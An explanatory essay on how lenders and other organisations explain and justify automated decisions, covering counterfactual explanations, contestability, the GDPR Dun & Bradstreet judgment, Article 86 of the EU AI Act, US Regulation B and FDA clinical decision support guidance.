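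A lender that uses only permitted information still needs a standard for turning a prediction into a decision. Suppose a system puts an applicant's chance of repaying a loan of 10,000 at 88%. The lender earns 1,000 in interest if she repays and loses 9,000 if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she repays, its expected profit is

1,000 × p − 9,000 × (1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0.90. At 0.88 the lender expects to lose 200, so it has a sensible reason to refuse. A public fund that exists to help people whom the banks turn away might accept that loss and lend. Both decisions can be reasonable, although both organisations use the same model and believe the same figure.

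The computer scientists Henin and Le Métayer (2021) make this point in general terms in *Beyond explainability*. They call explanations descriptive and intrinsic because an explanation depends only on the system. They call justifications normative and extrinsic because a justification judges the outcome against an outside norm, such as a law or a stated objective. Contesting a decision means arguing that it is bad by such a norm. ISO/IEC's justificatory mode of explanation also relies on outside standards.

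### Four questions about a refused loan

The commercial lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, so it refuses the applicant. It writes to her: "With 5,000 more income, we would have granted the loan." She could ask four questions about the refusal:

- *Is the score accurate?* Of past borrowers with scores near 88%, about 88 in 100 should have repaid. The lender can check this only for people who got loans.
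- *Are the factors permitted?* The lender has to compare the information that the model uses, and anything that stands in for forbidden information, with the law and its own policy.
- *Did the lender apply its rule correctly?* Suppose its policy counts regular overtime as income. She earns 30,000 in basic pay and 5,000 in overtime, but a clerk entered only 30,000. With the correct figure, the system would have put her chance of repaying at 90%, and the lender would have approved the loan.
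- *Can she contest the refusal?* She needs to reach someone with the authority to correct her file and run the application again.

The lender's sentence about her income is true of the model, given the income on file. But she already earns the extra 5,000, and she can't learn that from the sentence unless the lender also discloses the income it used, 30,000. Without that figure, she might look for a better-paid job when she only needs to send in her payslips.

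### Justification, recourse and contestability

A person who wants a loan next year needs different information from a person who wants to overturn today's refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes of explanations:

- *Justification* concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all. It covers the model's reliability as well as fairness and legitimacy, and it applies to everyone whom the model might affect. Developers and the organisation have to supply the evidence, since ordinary applicants can't test a model's reliability.
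- *Recourse* concerns future decisions. The applicant learns what she could change to get a better result next time.
- *Contestability* concerns a past decision. The applicant gets information that she can use to demand that the organisation revoke or review it.

Recourse is meant for cases where the refusal was correct and the lender wants to help. An applicant who contests a refusal assumes that something went wrong, and the lender may prefer that she doesn't find out what. She also has to find the error herself, whereas the lender has to show that its model is reliable. Huang and Grote therefore set a fairly low standard for the information she needs. It has to show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. This seems right, because an applicant who has seen only a letter can rarely prove more.

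Other researchers use "contestability" more broadly, to include protection against illegitimate or unaccountable systems. Huang and Grote prefer the narrow meaning because evidence about a model's use on a whole population may be useless to one applicant. For example, a report that the system is right about 95% of applicants wouldn't help her find the missing overtime.

### How counterfactual explanations work

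The lender's sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues made the method popular in 2017. Software typically looks for an altered application x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.90

where x is the real application, f is the model, and d measures how different the two applications are. The software only has to run the model on altered applications, so the method is cheap and works on opaque models. Anyone with access to the model can also check a counterfactual by entering the altered application.

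Which change is "smallest" depends on how people choose to measure differences. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with either 5,000 more in income or two more years in her job, so either explanation would be true of the model. The software might divide each change by how much people typically differ. If that is 20,000 for income and 5 years for time in a job, the changes have sizes of 0.25 and 0.4, and the lender will tell her about her income. If the software instead compares her with people of her own age, whose incomes differ by only 10,000, the income change has a size of 0.5, and the lender will tell her about her job.

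Either could be poor advice. To earn 5,000 more, she may have to change employers, which would reset her time in the job to zero and might lower her score again. Huang and Grote, citing Karimi and colleagues, note that counterfactual explanations often ignore how one feature affects another. Karimi and colleagues propose that lenders model these effects and recommend actions to applicants instead of showing them altered applications. The lender may also have changed its model by the time she applies again.

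### What a counterfactual lets someone contest

The most useful counterfactual for contesting a refusal may be one about a feature that the applicant can't change. If the lender's system would have approved her application with "male" in the gender field and everything else the same, she has clear grounds to demand a review. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision and gender wasn't the main reason for the refusal. A lender that wants to offer practical advice will sensibly set its software to vary only features that people can change, but the software will then never produce the counterfactual about gender.

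Testing one forbidden feature at a time isn't enough either. Suppose a Black woman's score is 86%, and changing either her recorded sex to male or her recorded race to white would raise it to 88%. Neither change alone gets her to the 90% she needs. But if making both changes raises her score to 91%, a white man with the same finances would have got the loan. With k yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten. Even if none of these changes affects the result, the model may be using a proxy for a forbidden feature, such as postcode in highly segregated areas.

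Sometimes a person needs more than the counterfactual to show that a decision was unreasonable. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and did badly on personality tests that the employers used to screen applicants. If he had learned that a better score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and that the illness didn't matter for the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported the second point. Another applicant with the same illness and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

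A person may also contest a prediction because the model's usual pattern doesn't apply to him. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital predicts that he has a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that his predicted risk would not have been high if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern is sensible in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the model is wrong about him even if it is accurate for most people.

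The counterfactual helped him, but only because he knew a lot about iron and his illness. The hospital may still be right about his risk for a different reason, since thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. His argument justifies a review, but the doctors would still have to examine him.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too much debt relative to her income. If the bank told her what ratio it required, she would notice the error, since she could calculate that hers was already low enough. But a counterfactual about something else would tell her nothing about the error. The bank could much more easily show her the figures on file and ask whether they are correct.

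The search for these counterfactuals keeps the lender's threshold fixed, so none of them shows whether the threshold is reasonable. An applicant who thinks that 90% is too strict needs to know how the lender chose it, and may also need a law or policy that supports her.

### Let applicants choose the questions

An organisation can choose to give only the counterfactuals that suit it. Huang and Grote cite Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who call this "explanation hacking". The lender in our example could always tell people about their income and never mention factors that might embarrass it, without saying anything false.

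Huang and Grote would let people ask several questions of their own about the model. The applicant could enter a different gender, then her overtime, then both. She could use what she knows about herself that the lender doesn't, and the lender could no longer choose which facts about the model she learns. But outsiders who can ask unlimited questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so the lender would have to limit the number. With ten questions, she could try only ten of the 1,023 combinations, so it matters which ones she picks. Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible suspicions first, or spreading the questions over different kinds of features.

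Huang and Grote also recommend case workers who know the law, the subject and the model, and so know which questions to ask, much as a doctor does about an unexplained headache. This would make counterfactual explanations far more useful, but it would remove much of their appeal, since they would no longer take few resources or be understandable to anyone. They accept this, and leave open how many resources it is reasonable to use.

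### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had relied on.

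An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value for each factor in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

The Court of Justice interpreted the right differently:

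- The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how.
- A complex formula doesn't satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system is no excuse for giving no explanation.
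- She can check whether her personal data are correct under a separate part of the same article, which gives her access to the data themselves.
- If the actual assessment differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency has to explain the difference.
- If the agency claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake.

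The GDPR right thus requires a description of the process, and the words "actually applied" mean that the description must be faithful. The right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The Court did not require the agency to show that CK was unlikely to pay her bill, but people in her position can raise that question because the GDPR also gives them the right to state their views and to have a human intervene.

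The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But Huang and Grote's examples show that an agency could give one true counterfactual and still leave the customer unable to discover discrimination. To serve the purpose of the right, a national court should therefore check which changes the agency has described. A table of results for several changes, including changes to sensitive data, would help CK much more than one sentence about her income.

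### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the score, the GDPR right may not apply, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that a score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR right does not. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

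The organisation has to give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This again describes the process, but more broadly, since it includes what the people did. For example, a lender would have to disclose whether its officers ever depart from the score, if that was part of how they reached the decision. Article 86 does not require evidence that the score was right, and gives no right of appeal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must still enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

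The right currently has little practical effect. Article 86 became applicable on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides about the draft of that regulation, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has a duty under Article 86 before then.

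Some applicants may have to wait longer. The AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps an old model unchanged could therefore avoid the duty, while systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only for people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. The GDPR may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed GDPR amendments were still being negotiated when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.

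### American rules on refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the applicant either the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or a notice that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she didn't reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The regulation's sample form lists reasons such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested."

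According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So the regulation requires a faithful description of part of the process, but it doesn't require evidence that the factor is a good predictor or give the applicant a right to a second decision. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law lets the applicant dispute errors in the report with the agency that compiled it.

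A lender can identify the principal reasons in more than one way, even with a simple scoring sheet. The commentary accepts two methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose she has 20 points for income and 10 for time in her job. People who only just passed average 28 and 14, so her larger shortfall is for income. All applicants average 24 and 19, so by the second method her larger shortfall is for time in her job. Each answer is accurate for its method, but neither shows what would have been enough to get the loan, and she would need a counterfactual to learn that.

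Despite these limits, the rule can help her. If she reads that her income was insufficient, she may ask what figure the lender used, and might then discover the missing overtime. A lender could send this reason, the counterfactual and the data on file in the same letter.

### When a clinician can review the advice

US law gives developers of medical software an incentive to make its advice open to review. Software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device, and so is not regulated as one, if it meets four criteria. One is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

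The agency recommends that developers give doctors the following in plain language:

- the software's purpose and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs about a patient, and how good that information has to be;
- the general method, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether these apply to their own patients;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data.

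The agency recommends this even for complex or secret software, but developers may use other approaches that let doctors review the basis for a result. One of its examples is a program that applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for patients with kidney failure. A doctor can read the guidelines and check whether they fit the patient. This test comes closest to requiring grounds for believing the result, because it calls for evidence of accuracy and facts about the case. It also calls for an outline of the process. The doctor can challenge the result only by disagreeing with it, and the test gives the patient no rights.

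The agency doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It also says that people rely too much on automated advice when they are in a hurry. So software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information may not be regulated as a device, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is.

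The X-ray system remains a device under the agency's oversight, however well its heat map explains the results, because another of the four criteria excludes software that analyses medical images. For software that does qualify, the criterion about reviewing the basis for advice concerns what the developer intends and supplies. Meeting it doesn't establish that doctors will catch wrong advice, and the trial with biased models gives some reason to doubt that they will. The agency says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis.

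### Explain the institution as well as the model

The refused applicant may have no complaint about her own data and still wonder why the lender uses this system. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose *institutional explanations* for questions like this. In medicine, some people want a post-hoc explanation for every result and others think high accuracy is enough. Theunissen and Browning argue that neither tells a doctor why she should rely on this system in this hospital for this kind of patient. She needs to know what the designers assumed, how they measured accuracy, whether they consulted its intended users, and who audits it for bias and failures.

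For the loan, an institutional explanation would include the reason for the 90% threshold, the rule on overtime, and the procedure for complaints. It could also cover how often the lender compares its scores with what borrowers repaid. An applicant or regulator can compare these with the law and other lenders' practices. Much of this is also evidence of reliability, so it can help justify believing the score as well as using it.

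An institution can be open and careful and still enter the wrong income for one person, so institutional explanations fall mainly under what Huang and Grote call justification and don't replace a way to contest a single decision. Some critics of a right to explanation would prefer independent bodies to establish that a model is safe, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves out the individual's agency. Regulators may well be better at finding a bias that affects thousands of applicants, but the applicant is most likely to know that she earns 5,000 in overtime.

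### Reasons that people write afterwards

Critics of post-hoc explanations worry that a lender could let an opaque model refuse people and then have staff, or a second program, find a respectable reason for each refusal. The lender might tell an applicant that her income was too low when the model refused her because of her postcode. If people can find a good reason for almost any decision, the reason is little evidence that the decision was good.

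The reply is that we already judge courts and officials largely by the reasons they publish. A judge may make up her mind because of a witness's manner and write the legal argument later. An appeal court reviews whether that argument supports the judgment under the law, not what led her to it. On this view, demanding more from a lender's model would be a double standard. Critics have raised the same objection to the right to explanation in general.

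The comparison is fair, but courts are stricter about reasons than it suggests. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts must judge an agency's decision by the grounds on which the agency acted, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later. In 2019 the same court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed the reason was contrived. Published reasons also commit a court to treating similar cases alike, and lawyers will quote them in later cases.

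People can hold a lender to its reasons in the same way. Suppose it says it refused the applicant because an income of 30,000 is too low for a loan of 10,000. If it lent the same amount to 40 people with lower incomes and otherwise similar finances, income can't be the whole reason. A regulator can check this in the lender's files without examining the model. If the lender applies the income rule to everyone, and the rule is lawful and sensible, the refusal may be reasonable even if staff wrote the reason down afterwards.

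Consistency is not enough when the legality of a decision depends on what actually influenced it. A lender might apply a good income rule strictly to women but make exceptions for men. The stated reason would be true of every woman it refused, and each refusal would look reasonable on its own. To expose the discrimination, someone has to compare the women with men who had the same income, or change the gender field and run the model again. European and American rules both require lenders to give the grounds they actually used, so the lender can't answer such evidence by arguing that the income rule would have been a good enough reason.
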